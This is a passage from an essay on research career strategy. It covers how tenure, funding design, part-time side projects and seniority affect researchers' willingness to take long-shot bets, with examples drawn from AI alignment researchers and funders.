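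Brogaard and colleagues' data fit a drop in effort about as well as a drop in willingness to take risks, since an economist who tries less hard will also write fewer home runs and more bombs. Publication records also can't show whether some of the quieter professors were working on something very difficult that didn't succeed. "Trying to do something innovative and failing looks a lot like shirking," they write. People studying tenure therefore have the same problem as those awarding it in Gross and Bergstrom's model, because neither can observe effort.

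### Biologists with time to fail

Tenure protects a salary, but in many fields research also needs grants. In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Its reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He got the grant, ignored the advice and put almost all his effort into the third project. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if the project had failed. It worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it.

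Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell this story to introduce a comparison between two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large nonprofit, funds selected scientists for five years and typically renews the funding at least once. It funds people rather than projects, so they can drop an idea that isn't working. Scientists describe the first review as lenient and based more on whether they have started something uncertain than on results. Those who lose the funding get two more years of money while they look for a replacement. A standard NIH grant pays for specified work over three to five years, and renewal is much less forgiving.

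Azoulay and colleagues compared Hughes scientists with NIH-funded scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious early-career prizes, weighting the data so that the two groups had similar records. They estimate that a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's total output by 39% and the number of papers among the 1% most cited by 96%. Hughes scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment. Taking more risks should lead to both more great successes and more failures, which is the pattern here but not in the economists' records. Hughes scientists also moved on to newer subjects, judging by the keywords on their papers.

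The Hughes institute chooses people it expects to do outstanding work, and its support brings money, prestige and good students as well as patience. Azoulay and colleagues' method accounts for lasting differences between the groups but cannot fully separate the effects of these advantages. Hughes scientists averaged 29 papers in their first five years, so hardly any can have resembled a theorist with no results to show.

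Still, every one of them had tenure or was on the way to it when the institute chose them, so they had whatever made the difference in addition to an academic post. Azoulay and colleagues draw on Manso's earlier theory that people explore most when an employer forgives early failure but rewards later success.

An invented example shows why both parts matter. A scientist works for two five-year terms, and each success is worth 1. A familiar method has a 60% chance of success in each term. A new method has a 20% chance in the first term. If it works, it has a 90% chance in the second, and if it fails, the scientist goes back to the familiar method.

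| How the employer pays | Familiar method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards every success, dismisses after an early failure | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Rewards every success, never dismisses | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| Rewards only success in the second term, never dismisses | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Pays the same whatever happens | Equal | Equal |

The first row resembles the years before tenure, and the new method is a terrible choice there. Job security narrows the relative gap between the methods but doesn't close it while every success still counts. Only the third row favours exploring. In the last row, pay is flat, so the scientist has no financial reason to prefer either method and the choice depends on temperament. Tenure falls between the second row and the last, since professors keep their jobs but still compete for grants, promotion and esteem. The Hughes appointments are closer to the third row, because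 the second review is much more sensitive to performance than the first.

A survey of academic researchers also suggests that security and long funding work best together. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) described a hypothetical grant to each researcher, varied its size and length at random, and asked how it would change their plans. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. The effects were small, and researchers might act differently with a real grant. Most would also have given up very little money for a longer grant. The survey implies that a long grant would have done less to encourage Ruth to take risks than it would a tenured professor, because she would still have needed to find a job when it ended.

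### Computer scientists and alignment

Most computer scientists who start on the tenure track at a leading American university seem to get tenure. In an online discussion of academic careers, one participant cited tenure rates across all subjects from 65% at Harvard to 90% at some other universities. The participant guessed that the rate in top computer science departments was about 80%, and thought getting hired was the hardest part. At those rates, a typical assistant professor could spend part of the week on an unpopular subject and still get tenure, but not on one that nobody in the department or elsewhere cared about.

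The same participant had not noticed computer scientists changing direction much after tenure, though this was only an impression. Junior and senior professors do work on different things, but the participant thought this mostly reflected what was fashionable when each of them was a student. If that is right, few computer scientists are waiting for tenure to start the research they care about. By the time they get tenure, they have spent a decade or more training in publishable work, and that may be what they like and are good at.

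Tenured professors also have less time for research than their contracts suggest. According to *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023), a survey of US professors, administrative duties often jump after tenure, which accounts for much of the fall in research hours. Long-shot research needs long stretches of concentration, and department chairs get few of them. A professor who wants more research time could use a grant to buy time away from teaching, as a doctoral student did with money from the Long-Term Future Fund.

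Some professors have moved into alignment. Stuart Russell was a leading AI researcher long before he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at his own university, the University of California, Berkeley. Much of the center's research concerns how an AI system could learn what people value. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post, argues that research on how AI can learn human values and research on interpretability both suit universities very well, because researchers can break them into concrete problems and publish the answers. A tenured professor who takes up either topic gives up fairly little, since the students still get papers.

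Some readers of the post objected that universities reward the wrong things. One argued that the need to publish pushes academics towards current AI systems and small, solvable subproblems, and away from uncertain long-term work. Another thought that whether a university is the right place for alignment work depends on the person and the project. Someone who already has a faculty post may be in an excellent position to do it, while someone without the credentials may be in a terrible one. That reader would fund a project by a particular professor, such as Russell or Jacob Steinhardt, but would not endow a chair in AI safety, because the university would probably spend the money on whatever its professors were already doing.

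Tripodi and colleagues' results give some support to that advice. If nearly all professors keep an old topic after tenure and add new ones gradually, then funding job security for professors in general will mostly produce more of the work they already do. A funder who wants long shots would do better to find the few professors who already want to work on them.

Such a professor mainly gives up standing. Musser describes a pivot penalty for changing field, with just over 7% of papers by established members of a discipline reaching the top 5% by citations, compared with 2% of papers by newcomers. Brandon Ogbunu, a tenured evolutionary biologist at Yale, writes a magazine column that earns him no professional credit, and Musser points out that he can do so because he has already succeeded by conventional standards. Ogbunu tells students who want to be like him that their work had "better be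 extra right and clear", because people will try to discredit it. A tenured professor can survive being discredited but will find it harder to win the next grant.

Tenure also protects only the professor. A doctoral student who joins the same long shot will be looking for a job in five years, and a postdoctoral researcher in two or three, with whatever papers the project has produced. The professor can be wrong about the definition of a goal for ten years and still have a job, but the students and postdocs need publishable results sooner. A responsible supervisor would have to give them something safer to publish or work on the long shot alone.

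## Keeping a safe main project beside a risky one

Steven Byrnes, a physicist in Boston, took up alignment research as a hobby in 2019 and kept his ordinary job until a donor offered to pay him to do it full time. In the comments on Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he calls this "the extremely-low-risk option", since he was never out of work. People without tenure can try something similar by keeping one line of work that pays the rent or builds a CV alongside another that can fail without ruining them.

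### How a hobby became a job

Byrnes had worked since 2015 at Draper, a nonprofit research laboratory, on projects including satellites, navigation software and lidar. With this job and two young children, he set himself a low goal of learning enough to leave useful comments on other people's posts. He gave an introductory talk about alignment once and failed to give it a second time. Then he blogged about some ideas of his own, which turned out to be bad, and later about different ones.

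After about a year of posts on the newer ideas, Byrnes applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which rejected him. The fund told him what his application lacked, but he had so little free time that he could only work on it slowly. Meanwhile, people passed the application around, and a few months later he was offered a year's funding from elsewhere. He thanked Beth Barnes and the Centre for Effective Altruism's donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a randomly drawn winner decides where it all goes.

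Byrnes began full-time research in March 2021, and the Astera Institute has supported him since August 2022. He studies how to align a kind of AI that nobody yet knows how to build, one that learns the way he thinks the human brain does. In the 2024 edition of his annual review, *My AGI safety research*, he reported a great deal of progress on how the brain produces human social instincts. In 2025 he turned to the alignment problem itself, and in the next edition he compared that year to wading through waist-deep mud. He described two rough plans there and said that both have severe problems, which may be impossible to fix. He was still posting new work in August 2026.

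His long shot has not succeeded, but it has given him more than five years of paid research. His spare-time work only had to persuade a funder to pay him, and he has worked on the harder part full time. His story is therefore much better evidence that a hobby can lead to funding than that anyone can solve a hard problem in their spare time.

He also depends on funders who read what he writes. In a comment on the funding site Manifund, he says he could not have entered the field without LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. He adds that whenever he considers sending his safety ideas to a journal, he decides against it. A university committee would find few papers by him on the subject he has worked on for five years.

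### What kind of job leaves room for a hobby

Byrnes writes in *Changing the world through slack & hobbies* (2022) that his progress on alignment depended on which project he had at work. He cared about the lidar project for self-driving cars and sometimes felt that its survival depended on him. During those periods he thought about lidar at night and in the shower, and his alignment work slowed down. The military navigation software interested him much less, so while he worked on it, his mind went back to alignment in the evenings and he made faster progress.

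A dull job doesn't help everyone. A software engineer at a startup, who had regular conversations with an alignment researcher, commented on the post that they had tried the same thing and failed. The engineer chose a paper to analyse and planned to publish a short article extending it, but never finished, mainly because the job took so much energy that the engineer gave the project little time and was tired for most of it. The paper also turned out to have little to do with AI safety. The engineer then negotiated a raise, saved money and planned to quit for a period of full-time research.

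Both had jobs they could stop thinking about in the evening, but the engineer disliked programming and came home drained. Byrnes recommends a pleasant job with reasonable hours that the person is very good at. An experienced physicist can easily follow that advice, but a newcomer to a profession is rarely very good at it yet, and the engineer had been working for less than two years.

It can take years to find such a job. *Doing Research Part-Time is Great*, by chillphysicsenjoyer, describes unpaid biophysics research with a British university group alongside a day job in finance. The arrangement took about four years to set up. The writer worked at large companies until they could reliably leave at about five o'clock, then emailed possible supervisors for around two years before a group agreed to teach them. They had the supervision that Byrnes lacked, although work with an established laboratory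 group is probably closer to incremental research than to a long shot.

### Safe papers and a side project that stalled

Byrnes had already tried to combine safe and risky work as a doctoral student. He had gone into physics to invent better solar cells. His first two laboratories did fashionable research on related physics, but he thought this research had no chance of making solar cells cheaper or better. He co-authored two papers there, which had 1,400 and 500 citations by 2022.

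He then moved to a laboratory that did not work on solar cells. He had outside funding, so his topic did not depend on his supervisor's grants. In his free time he thought of a solar cell that might be useful in practice. He found collaborators and they published a paper, but nothing practical came of it, partly because the patent office rejected their application. In another free-time project, Byrnes tidied up some code he had written to simulate how light behaves in solar cells and put it online. People at two or more solar cell companies have told him they use it.

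He concludes that a project that has to be both important and immediately fundable will be a compromise on both counts, so it is better to pursue these goals in separate projects. His own history only partly supports this. The code was useful, but it was never a long shot. The riskier project stalled, but this did him no harm because he had two highly cited papers and finished his doctorate.

Other students never get to their risky project. One commenter on Wentworth's guide was in the seventh year of a PhD, with a thesis very unlikely to be useful for alignment and "vague ambitions" of working in the field. The commenter advised students to treat only the first two years or so of a doctorate as preparation and to spend the rest on the problem they came to work on. Following this advice would help with alignment, but it would also make the student's main project risky again.

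### Three years, divided

Suppose a researcher spends three years full time on a long shot with a 5% chance of success. If failure leaves nothing to publish, 95% of people who do this would have nothing to publish after three years.

A second researcher gives the long shot 30% of each week and spends the rest on incremental research, which has a 50% chance of yielding a paper in any given year. If progress is proportional to time, the long shot has a 1.5% chance of success. The chance of three years without a paper is $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. The chance of ending with nothing at all is therefore

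$$0.985 \times 0.125 \approx 0.12$$

Most people would accept the second researcher's trade, which lowers the chance of a breakthrough by 3.5 percentage points and the chance of ending with nothing from 95% to about 12%.

Splitting time this way does not reduce the field's expected output either, as long as progress is proportional to time. A hundred researchers who each spend 30% of their time on long shots would produce 1.5 breakthroughs on average, the same as if 30 of them worked on long shots full time and the other 70 did safe research. But 28 or 29 of the 30 specialists would end with nothing, compared with about 12 of the hundred who split their time.

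Now suppose a long shot gets nowhere unless the researcher gives it at least half their time. Someone who spends 30% of their time on it then has almost no chance of success. They still have an 87.5% chance of at least one paper, but they have wasted almost eleven months of work. The hundred researchers who split their time would produce no breakthroughs, while the 30 specialists would still produce 1.5.

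Whether to split one's time therefore depends heavily on how progress varies with time spent, and nobody seems to have measured this for research like alignment theory.

### Does a hard problem need full attention?

In *On Independent Research* (2019), Venkatesh Rao, an independent writer, says he thinks real research is a poor fit for spare time. He describes a blog post as at most a week of effort, with up to three hours of invisible work for each hour that produces something visible, and he thinks that is manageable as a hobby. Research takes a long time to produce anything that even a sympathetic reader would understand, and it needs more than ten hours of notes, dead ends and discarded options for each visible hour. By that ratio, someone who spends 30% of three years on a long shot will have less than a month's worth of visible work at the end.

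Rao offers no data, but Byrnes's experience with lidar suggests the same thing. The lidar project took up his working hours and also the idle thinking that his hobby relied on. A safe project that takes 70% of the week could therefore use nearly all of a researcher's useful attention if it is interesting enough.

A researcher may be able to contribute to a long shot in a few hours a week if somebody else works on it full time. In *I should consider asymmetric part-time collaborators*, Andy Matuschak gives the example of two essays that Michael Nielsen wrote with Patrick Collison and Kanjun Qiu. Nielsen led the projects and did the writing. His collaborators regularly discussed the ideas with him in depth and looked into subtopics of their own. They mostly avoided tasks that Nielsen would have had to wait for, so they could do more or less as their other commitments allowed.

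The arrangement of a safe job with essays on the side would also suit alignment theory. Ruth worked mostly alone for three years, and a colleague with a safe job could have spent two evenings a week looking for holes in her definition. That would have given her a critic she could overrule, at no risk to the colleague, but it would not have made her own position safer.

Slow progress also means it takes longer to find out that an idea is wrong. The Alignment Research Center may need 6 to 12 months to rule out its approach, and at 30% of full time that would become 20 to 40 months.

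People may also continue a side project for longer than they should. A reader of Byrnes's draft warned that a side project has no clear point of failure, because someone who never tries very hard can always excuse a lack of success. The reader knew several people who had put a lot of time into side projects that weren't succeeding, and suspected that a full-time attempt would have made them give up. Byrnes answers that they should just stop, which a hobbyist can do without asking anyone. He has done this himself, since alignment was his fifth serious hobby. But a lack of outside pressure to stop won't help people who find it hard to give up a project. They could decide in advance on a date and a result that would make them stop, and tell a friend.

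### When the safe work takes over

Safe work usually has deadlines and other people waiting for it, while a long shot has neither, so a week planned as 70% safe work can easily end up at 90%.

Cutting one's paid hours doesn't always free up time. In *To be, or not to be, part-time in academia*, the biologist M. Emília Santos describes working half time for four months and then 80% for six months after her second maternity leave. She had trouble fitting her workload into the reduced hours and went back to full time in 2024. She had cut her hours to look after her children and her own health, not to work on a side project, but a researcher who gives up a fifth of their salary for a free day could have the same trouble.

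Researchers can better protect time for risky work if someone else expects to see it, such as a collaborator they meet every week. Byrnes got some of this from people who commented on his posts, though he still found himself thinking about lidar. A safe project that is well understood and slightly boring is also easier to set aside at the end of the week. Most of the professors in the study of tenure seem to have kept an old topic while they started a new one.

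### What an employer may claim

An employer may object to side work or own the results. Contracts at technology companies often give the company ownership of whatever an employee invents in its line of business, even at home. California law prevents a company from claiming an invention that an employee made entirely in their own time and without its equipment or trade secrets, unless the invention relates to the company's business or research, or results from the employee's work for it. This gives engineers at AI companies little protection, because most alignment research relates to the company's business.

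Confidentiality can be a bigger problem than ownership for a theorist. A company would gain little from owning a mathematical definition of a goal, but it might not want an employee to blog about how AI systems fail. The employee would have to leave out everything they learned at work, which may be hard to separate from what they worked out on their own.

The easiest way to avoid an employer's claim on a side project is to work in another industry. A bank, for example, has no obvious claim on an employee's biophysics research. Someone who wants to stay in AI should get written permission before starting the project, when there is no work yet to dispute.

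A researcher can also do the long shot at work. Transformer reports that in the early 2010s, people who wanted to study alignment found that companies such as DeepMind gave them the freedom and dedicated time to do so. An employer that agrees to this has no reason to object, but it can withdraw the time when a product is late. Byrnes considered a version of this arrangement, in which he would have joined his colleagues' government-funded project on uncertainty in machine learning, and was later glad that nothing came of the idea. He thinks he did far better by writing whatever he liked in his few free hours, though he can't know how the other project would have gone.

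### Taking turns

A researcher can also alternate, spending a year or two on safe work, then a year on the long shot alone. The table compares the options using the invented numbers above. It assumes that a full year of safe work has a 71% chance of yielding a paper, since working 70% of a year gives a 50% chance.

| How the researcher spends three years | Chance of success if progress is proportional to time | Chance of success if the long shot needs at least half the week | Chance of ending with nothing, if progress is proportional |
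|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot full time | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 30% of every week on the long shot | 1.5% | About 0% | 12% |
| One year on the long shot, two on safe work | 1.7% | 1.7% | 8% |

Alternating safe and risky years looks better here, mainly because the risky year gets the researcher's full attention. That year also ends on a fixed date, which avoids the problem of side projects that drag on without clearly failing. Journals and conferences take months to decide, so a paper from the last safe year may well come out during the risky one, making the gap on the CV look shorter.

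The table leaves out the time it takes to get started. If it takes three months to get properly into a problem, a one-year attempt loses a quarter of its time and a three-year attempt only a twelfth. Some long shots may also need three unbroken years, in which case a single year is no more useful than 30% of every week. The researcher also needs a job to return to, which is easy to arrange with the kind of protected leave discussed for founders and much harder without it.

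The break can be shorter than a year. A reader with about three years of savings told Wentworth that they might spend eight weeks trying to solve alignment and then apply for a grant. Wentworth thought eight weeks was a bit short for doing anything at all and suggested 12 to 16. He added that a write-up of how the reader approached the problem would matter more than the results. Few employers offer three months of leave, but universities offer sabbaticals, and Byrnes says that Stuart Russell became seriously interested in alignment during one.

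Splitting each week between a safe project and a risky one gives the researcher much longer to change their mind than alternating between them. Byrnes's first ideas were bad, but he lost only some evenings on them. In a single year of full-time work, he might have spent most of the money finding that out. He thinks people choose better problems as a hobby but have more time and resources in a job, which suggests choosing a long shot in spare time and attempting it during a period of full-time work. Spare hours are then enough for the choosing, even if the attempt needs at least half the week.

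People who plan to do the safe part first may put off the risky part for too long. Prometheus writes in *Prometheus's Shortform* of having planned since 2015 to work on AI. Lacking a technical background, Prometheus first took a computer science degree and then a job in cybersecurity, to get established and save money. "I thought I had all the time in the world," Prometheus writes. Frustrated at having waited so long, Prometheus left the job in autumn 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund for a year of training.

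Part of that wait was unavoidable, because the degree came first. But an alignment solution is worth much less if it arrives after the systems it was meant for. Suppose there is a 15% chance each year that a long shot becomes pointless, because somebody has solved the problem another way or it is too late. After two safe years, the long shot keeps 72% of its value on average, and after seven it keeps only 32%. A researcher who wants to alternate between safe and risky years should therefore set the date of the first risky year before starting the safe ones.

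## Who should take the riskiest bets: the arguments tested

Prometheus regretted waiting so long to take a risk. Dan Braun thinks AI safety researchers are generally too cautious. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, and his own research is ambitious. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) examines what structure a network's internal values take on in training and how the network computes with them.

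In a short LessWrong post from about May 2026, Braun wrote that he wished the median AI safety researcher chose much more ambitious problems, and he blamed the incentives in jobs and funding. He thanked people who had taken risks on ambitious directions that failed, including directions that others could see at the time would fail, as long as the work was unlikely to do harm. He had planned to list such work but felt uncomfortable deciding what to leave out.

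One reader agreed about jobs, since many are at AI companies that push people towards whatever problems are important at the moment, but disagreed about funding, thinking LessWrong's users were already too credulous about ambitious new directions. Braun named some bets he considered worthwhile, including agent foundations and Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like AI. A reply pointed out that Byrnes does have funding. Braun answered that Byrnes could probably earn at least ten times as much doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company, and that people who make such sacrifices deserve praise. Someone else objected that praise doesn't cover living expenses.

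Another reader asked who the advice was for. The median AI safety researcher is probably new to the field and may be new to research, and this reader didn't think they should be much more ambitious. The reader would probably have agreed if Braun had meant the typical hour of research, weighted by experience, rather than the median researcher. Braun accepted that narrow projects are valuable, especially for new researchers, if people know why they are doing them. So the two mostly differ over which researchers should be ambitious.

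### Money, and people who can judge a proposal

A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving answered the complaint about funding with a rough count from memory. Over the previous year, it had made about $40 million in grants for one kind of ambitious technical research. To qualify, the work had to use mathematical methods to strive for stronger assurance that AI systems are safe. The researchers also had to be trying to reduce the risk of misalignment and know the LessWrong literature very well. The grantmaker said that this did not settle whether funders discourage ambition, and that Coefficient Giving wanted to spend more. (This is separate from the roughly $40 million that Coefficient Giving planned to spend over five months on a 2025 call for proposals.)

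British public bodies fund similar work. The government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has announced the first 60 grants from its £27 million Alignment Project. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* describes 15 projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each, including one on extracting knowledge from an AI system.

If a researcher costs $250,000 a year with overheads and computing, $40 million would pay for 160 people for a year. That is more than ten times the 12 people in the 2025 headcount for agent foundations and theoretical safety research, although the categories don't match exactly. So a lack of money seems unlikely to be the main obstacle for a theorist whom the funders already know. The comparison is much weaker evidence about newcomers, because the criteria exclude anyone who hasn't absorbed the field's literature.

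Finding people to judge the proposals may be harder. One commenter, who had been around a lot of grantmaking but had not been present for a decision on such projects, was 80% confident that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate ambitious proposals. Those people tend to have strong opinions and favourite research directions. The commenter wanted the same 10 to 20 people to do everything.

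Suppose 300 ambitious proposals arrive in a year and each needs three competent judges to spend five hours apiece on it. That is 4,500 hours of work. Split among 15 people, it comes to 300 hours each, or seven and a half weeks full-time. These are also the people the field most wants doing research. But Braun says that funders consult top interpretability researchers far less than those researchers could handle, so the shortage of judges may be partly due to funders not asking them.

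Funders disagree about how much training grantmakers need. In a May 2026 dispute in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one commenter said people spend a month or two looking into the field for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, then direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and underfunded. The commenter wondered why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if this worked, and why the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept doing it if it didn't. lukeprog, speaking for Coefficient Giving, replied that its needs vary and that some roles more or less require several years of prior work.

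Both may be right. A newcomer with common sense can find out in a month whether an organisation has good staff and too little money, but could spend a month on Ruth's 150 pages of notes and still not know whether her definition was close to working.

A lottery would make the judges' task easier, because they would only have to reject the clearly hopeless proposals and draw lots among the rest. In Undark's *Risk Aversion in Science Stifles Innovation* (2026), Brandon Ogbunu recommends testing structured lotteries, among other changes, and says that only small areas of science use such methods so far. The drawback for a researcher's career is that an employer would learn very little from a lottery win, whereas a competitive grant is an endorsement the researcher can show.

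### What senior researchers have in their favour

When few people can judge the research, those with a long record have an advantage because funders can go by their past work. Senior researchers also have some advantages in the research itself, most obviously that they can fail and try again.

Take the earlier long shot with a 3% chance of success over four years. A 25-year-old has time for ten attempts before 65 and a tenured professor of 45 has time for five. Let $n$ be the number of attempts a researcher has time for and $q$ the chance that a failure drives the researcher out of the field for good. The average number of attempts the researcher actually makes is

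$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\big(0.97\,(1-q)\big)^k$$

| Researcher | Attempts there is time for | Chance that a failure ends the career | Average attempts made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, little support | 10 | 40% | 2.4 |
| Junior, good support after failure | 10 | 10% | 5.8 |
| Tenured professor | 5 | 0% | 4.7 |

With these invented percentages, the professor makes about twice as many attempts as the unsupported junior, but the junior makes more if the chance that failure ends their career is below about 16%. The comparison depends heavily on that chance, which nobody has measured. Even the NIH applicants who narrowly missed funding were more likely to leave the system, and three years without a result probably hurts a career more. Still, a funder may not have to choose between backing tenured people and letting juniors' careers end in failure. A grant that supports someone in the months after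 a failure, like the one Habryka recommended for a researcher between jobs, could make a junior the better investment.

Senior people are also supposed to have better judgement. One commenter on Braun's post said that ambitious research programmes tend to go with inexperience, and thought this was a pity because experience is extremely important and probably undervalued. If the pattern is real, beginners may not see how hard a problem is, or experienced people may have more to lose. Experienced people may also have learned that most ambitious directions are hopeless, in which case urging them to be bolder means asking them to ignore the judgement that made them attractive candidates for risky bets.

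Commenters also doubted that being good at choosing problems in another field makes someone much better at choosing them in alignment. A scientist who has run 30 ordinary projects has found out 30 times whether they chose well. Someone who has made two ten-year bets on alignment has found out at most twice, and perhaps never, since no one has solved the problem.

The third advantage concerns failure itself. Suppose an approach has a 30% chance of being sound. If it is sound, a strong senior researcher would make it work within three years 60% of the time, and a beginner 10% of the time. After the senior researcher fails, the chance that the approach is sound drops to about 15%:

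$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7} \approx 0.15$$

After a beginner fails, the estimated chance that the approach works drops only to about 28%. Other researchers therefore learn a lot from a senior researcher's failure and almost nothing from a beginner's, even if both report their results equally honestly. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its negative results on sparse autoencoders, readers could assume that the team knew how to use the method.

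This is a strong argument for having experienced people try an approach that many others are considering, because one credible failure can save a dozen people a year each, but it is weaker if nobody else is interested in the approach. It also depends on readers knowing that the senior researcher really tried, and a half-hearted attempt by a famous person could put people off a sound idea for years. In the example, the approach still has a 15% chance of working after the failure, which is better than most long shots have at the start.

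### What they would give up

If Braun is right that Byrnes could earn ten times as much, few people in senior posts at AI companies will follow him. Those who stay may also do some good by donating their pay. Suppose an engineer at an AI company gives away $210,000 a year, enough to fund three independent researchers at $70,000 each. Leaving to pursue a long shot would end that funding. The move makes sense only if the engineer has a better chance of success than those three combined, or if nobody can identify three people worth funding, which is quite plausible given the shortage of people who can judge such work.

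Senior researchers who take long shots also give up ordinary research that may be very good. Suppose that in three years a senior researcher could either pursue a long shot with a 6% chance of success or produce 12 useful incremental results, while a junior could pursue it with a 2% chance or produce three results. If the senior takes the long shot and the junior does the incremental work, the field gets a 6% chance of a breakthrough and three results. If they swap, it gets a 2% chance and 12 results. Assigning the long shot to the senior therefore gains four percentage points but loses nine results, which is worthwhile only if a breakthrough is worth more than 225 incremental results (9 ÷ 0.04).

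If breakthroughs are worth less than that, the senior should leave the long shot to the junior, despite having three times the junior's chance. Braun says people in his discussion disagree about how much more valuable ambitious work is than incremental work, and that he thinks the difference is larger than his critic does. In this example, who should take the bet depends on the size of that difference.

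Lost supervision adds to the downside. Ngo writes in *AGI safety career advice* that alignment is short of mentors, and the employers MATS interviewed described a similar shortage of senior staff. A senior researcher who spends three years working alone on one problem may leave several beginners with nobody to point out their mistakes.

Habit is harder to measure. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, TsviBT warns that people often go for years without questioning the assumptions that determine what they work on, and get stuck in research that depends on them. Universities can encourage this from the beginning. Musser reports that when Ogbunu was choosing a graduate school in 2003, a prospective adviser gave him a ten-year plan to study one family of viruses, then a related family, and then apply for a grant to start a laboratory. Ogbunu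 was dismayed, but now calls it "good advice for a broken incentive system". People who follow such advice for ten years may reach a permanent post with little practice at anything else.

Moving into alignment also used to hurt professors' reputations. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told the publication Transformer that academics viewed the field as suspiciously as they would someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". This stigma is fading as the idea of transformative AI becomes mainstream.

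Finally, when a senior researcher who runs a group makes a risky bet, other people share the risk. If a tenured professor takes on two doctoral students every five years and pursues one idea for ten years, four students' theses depend on that idea. Staff at a nonprofit with a single agenda share the risk too, although they at least knew the agenda when they joined.

### Why a junior researcher might gamble

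Beginners have less to give up. They have no laboratory to run and no reputation in an old subject, and they often have fewer people to support. Ngo says in *AGI safety career advice* that deep learning is a much shallower field than physics or mathematics, so first-year undergraduate maths is enough to start research in it, though coding skill matters more. A young theorist who can program can therefore move fairly quickly into practical work if a theory fails, at least until AI systems do most of that work.

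It is harder to show that newcomers bring fresh ideas. They haven't spent ten years working within the field's assumptions, so they may question them more easily. But TsviBT warns that many people who think they are questioning the assumptions have only picked the easiest one to question, and use it to avoid learning what others have found. Another commenter on Braun's post thought that trying to be ambitious often makes research worse, because people stop following interesting results that they don't yet know how to scale up. That commenter would instead encourage creative work, which a student can do without first deciding that it will solve alignment.

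Musser reports that Bergstrom used to advise graduate students to play it safe. One student made the boldest argument for gambling early when he told Bergstrom that he would almost certainly lose anyway.

Suppose a student has a 10% chance of a permanent academic post by doing safe work and an 8% chance by gambling on a long shot. That two-point drop is small if a success would also be a more important discovery. But many of the 92 in 100 gamblers who miss out have little to show for their work, whereas the 90 in 100 cautious students who miss out have papers that could get them a research job at a company or a nonprofit.

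The student's reasoning is therefore sound for someone who would leave research if their academic career failed and could get a good job without publications. Someone who would be content with any research job has much more to lose. The reasoning also depends on hiring committees recognising a success, which is doubtful in alignment theory.

A lack of judgement is a bigger problem than a lack of courage. *AGI safety career advice* says that alignment theory seems to require exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine-learning theory and subtle philosophical intuitions. Few people in their twenties have all of these, and those who lack one may not notice. Thomas Kwa's inexperienced team at MIRI spent most of a year on problems it then dropped.

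Beginners can practise judging alignment proposals over some evenings, without staking a career on it. TsviBT recommends inventing a complete proposal for safe advanced AI, working out the fundamental reason it can't succeed, and doing this five or ten times as often as one would otherwise. They suggest starting with whole proposals because someone who works on one component can hide the hard part in another. However, a beginner has nobody to check whether the flaw they found is real, and TsviBT says their own attempts to mentor people had "unknown success". Commenters said MATS had tried to teach this kind of judgement with mixed results, and one blamed a lack of feedback on whether anybody had improved.

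The damage from an early failure may also last. Losing a race to publish hurt novices in structural biology much more than experienced scientists. A junior researcher who wants to take a risk should therefore look for a project whose failure would be clear within a year, preferably under a supervisor who can describe the effort to the next employer. That rules out a project like Ruth's but allows one like ARC's.

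### What the evidence on age can settle

The evidence covered so far does not show that young scientists are much more original than older ones. If they were, their originality could outweigh their lack of judgement.

If a scientist's most cited paper comes at a random point in the sequence of their papers, as it did in samples chosen without regard to tenure, someone who will write 40 papers has a 25% chance that it is among the first ten. Young scientists write many career-making papers partly because they write a lot of papers. Under this pattern, each of a scientist's papers is equally likely to be their most cited, whatever their age when they write it. But this compares papers by the same scientist, so it can't show whether a good researcher of 50 is more likely to solve a given problem than a good researcher of 25.

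Musser reports that younger and older scientists suffer the same pivot penalty when they publish outside their home discipline. The researchers infer that reputation can't be the whole explanation, because young scientists are unknown in their old field too. They found that newcomers' papers don't follow the field's citation standards and engage little with its established knowledge. The penalty has grown over the decades, which Dashun Wang attributes to increasing specialisation.

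For alignment, this means that a famous physicist who takes up the subject at 55 shouldn't expect seniority to make their papers do better than a student's. If the papers do badly, though, the physicist still has a salary, and the student may not.

The novelty of American professors' work rose slightly around the time they got tenure, which is some evidence that originality doesn't collapse in mid-career. Reviewers do seem to treat age as important, since the European Research Council's panels penalised a record of highly novel work more heavily in early-career applicants than in established ones. An unusual idea may therefore be easier to fund when someone older proposes it, even if its quality doesn't depend on the proposer's age.

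These studies leave out projects that found nothing, and they cover ordinary science, where the typical novel paper is far less risky than a long shot. They give no strong reason to assign long shots by age. A funder would learn more by asking whether the applicant could survive a failure and who would criticise the work.

### People who can pay their own way

Someone without a permanent post can survive a failed project if they have enough savings. With living expenses of $50,000 a year, a three-year project followed by six months of job hunting takes $175,000. An engineer who can save $90,000 a year needs about two years to reach that amount, while a university researcher who can save $15,000 a year needs almost twelve.

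Savings remove several of the problems of living on grants. A self-funded researcher doesn't have to show progress after six months or get a funder to understand the idea first, and a donor's bankruptcy can't end the project. Self-funding also helps the field, because an idea that every funder dislikes can be tested only if somebody pays for it without their approval. Researchers who don't have to please the same few funders are also freer to choose bets unlike everyone else's.

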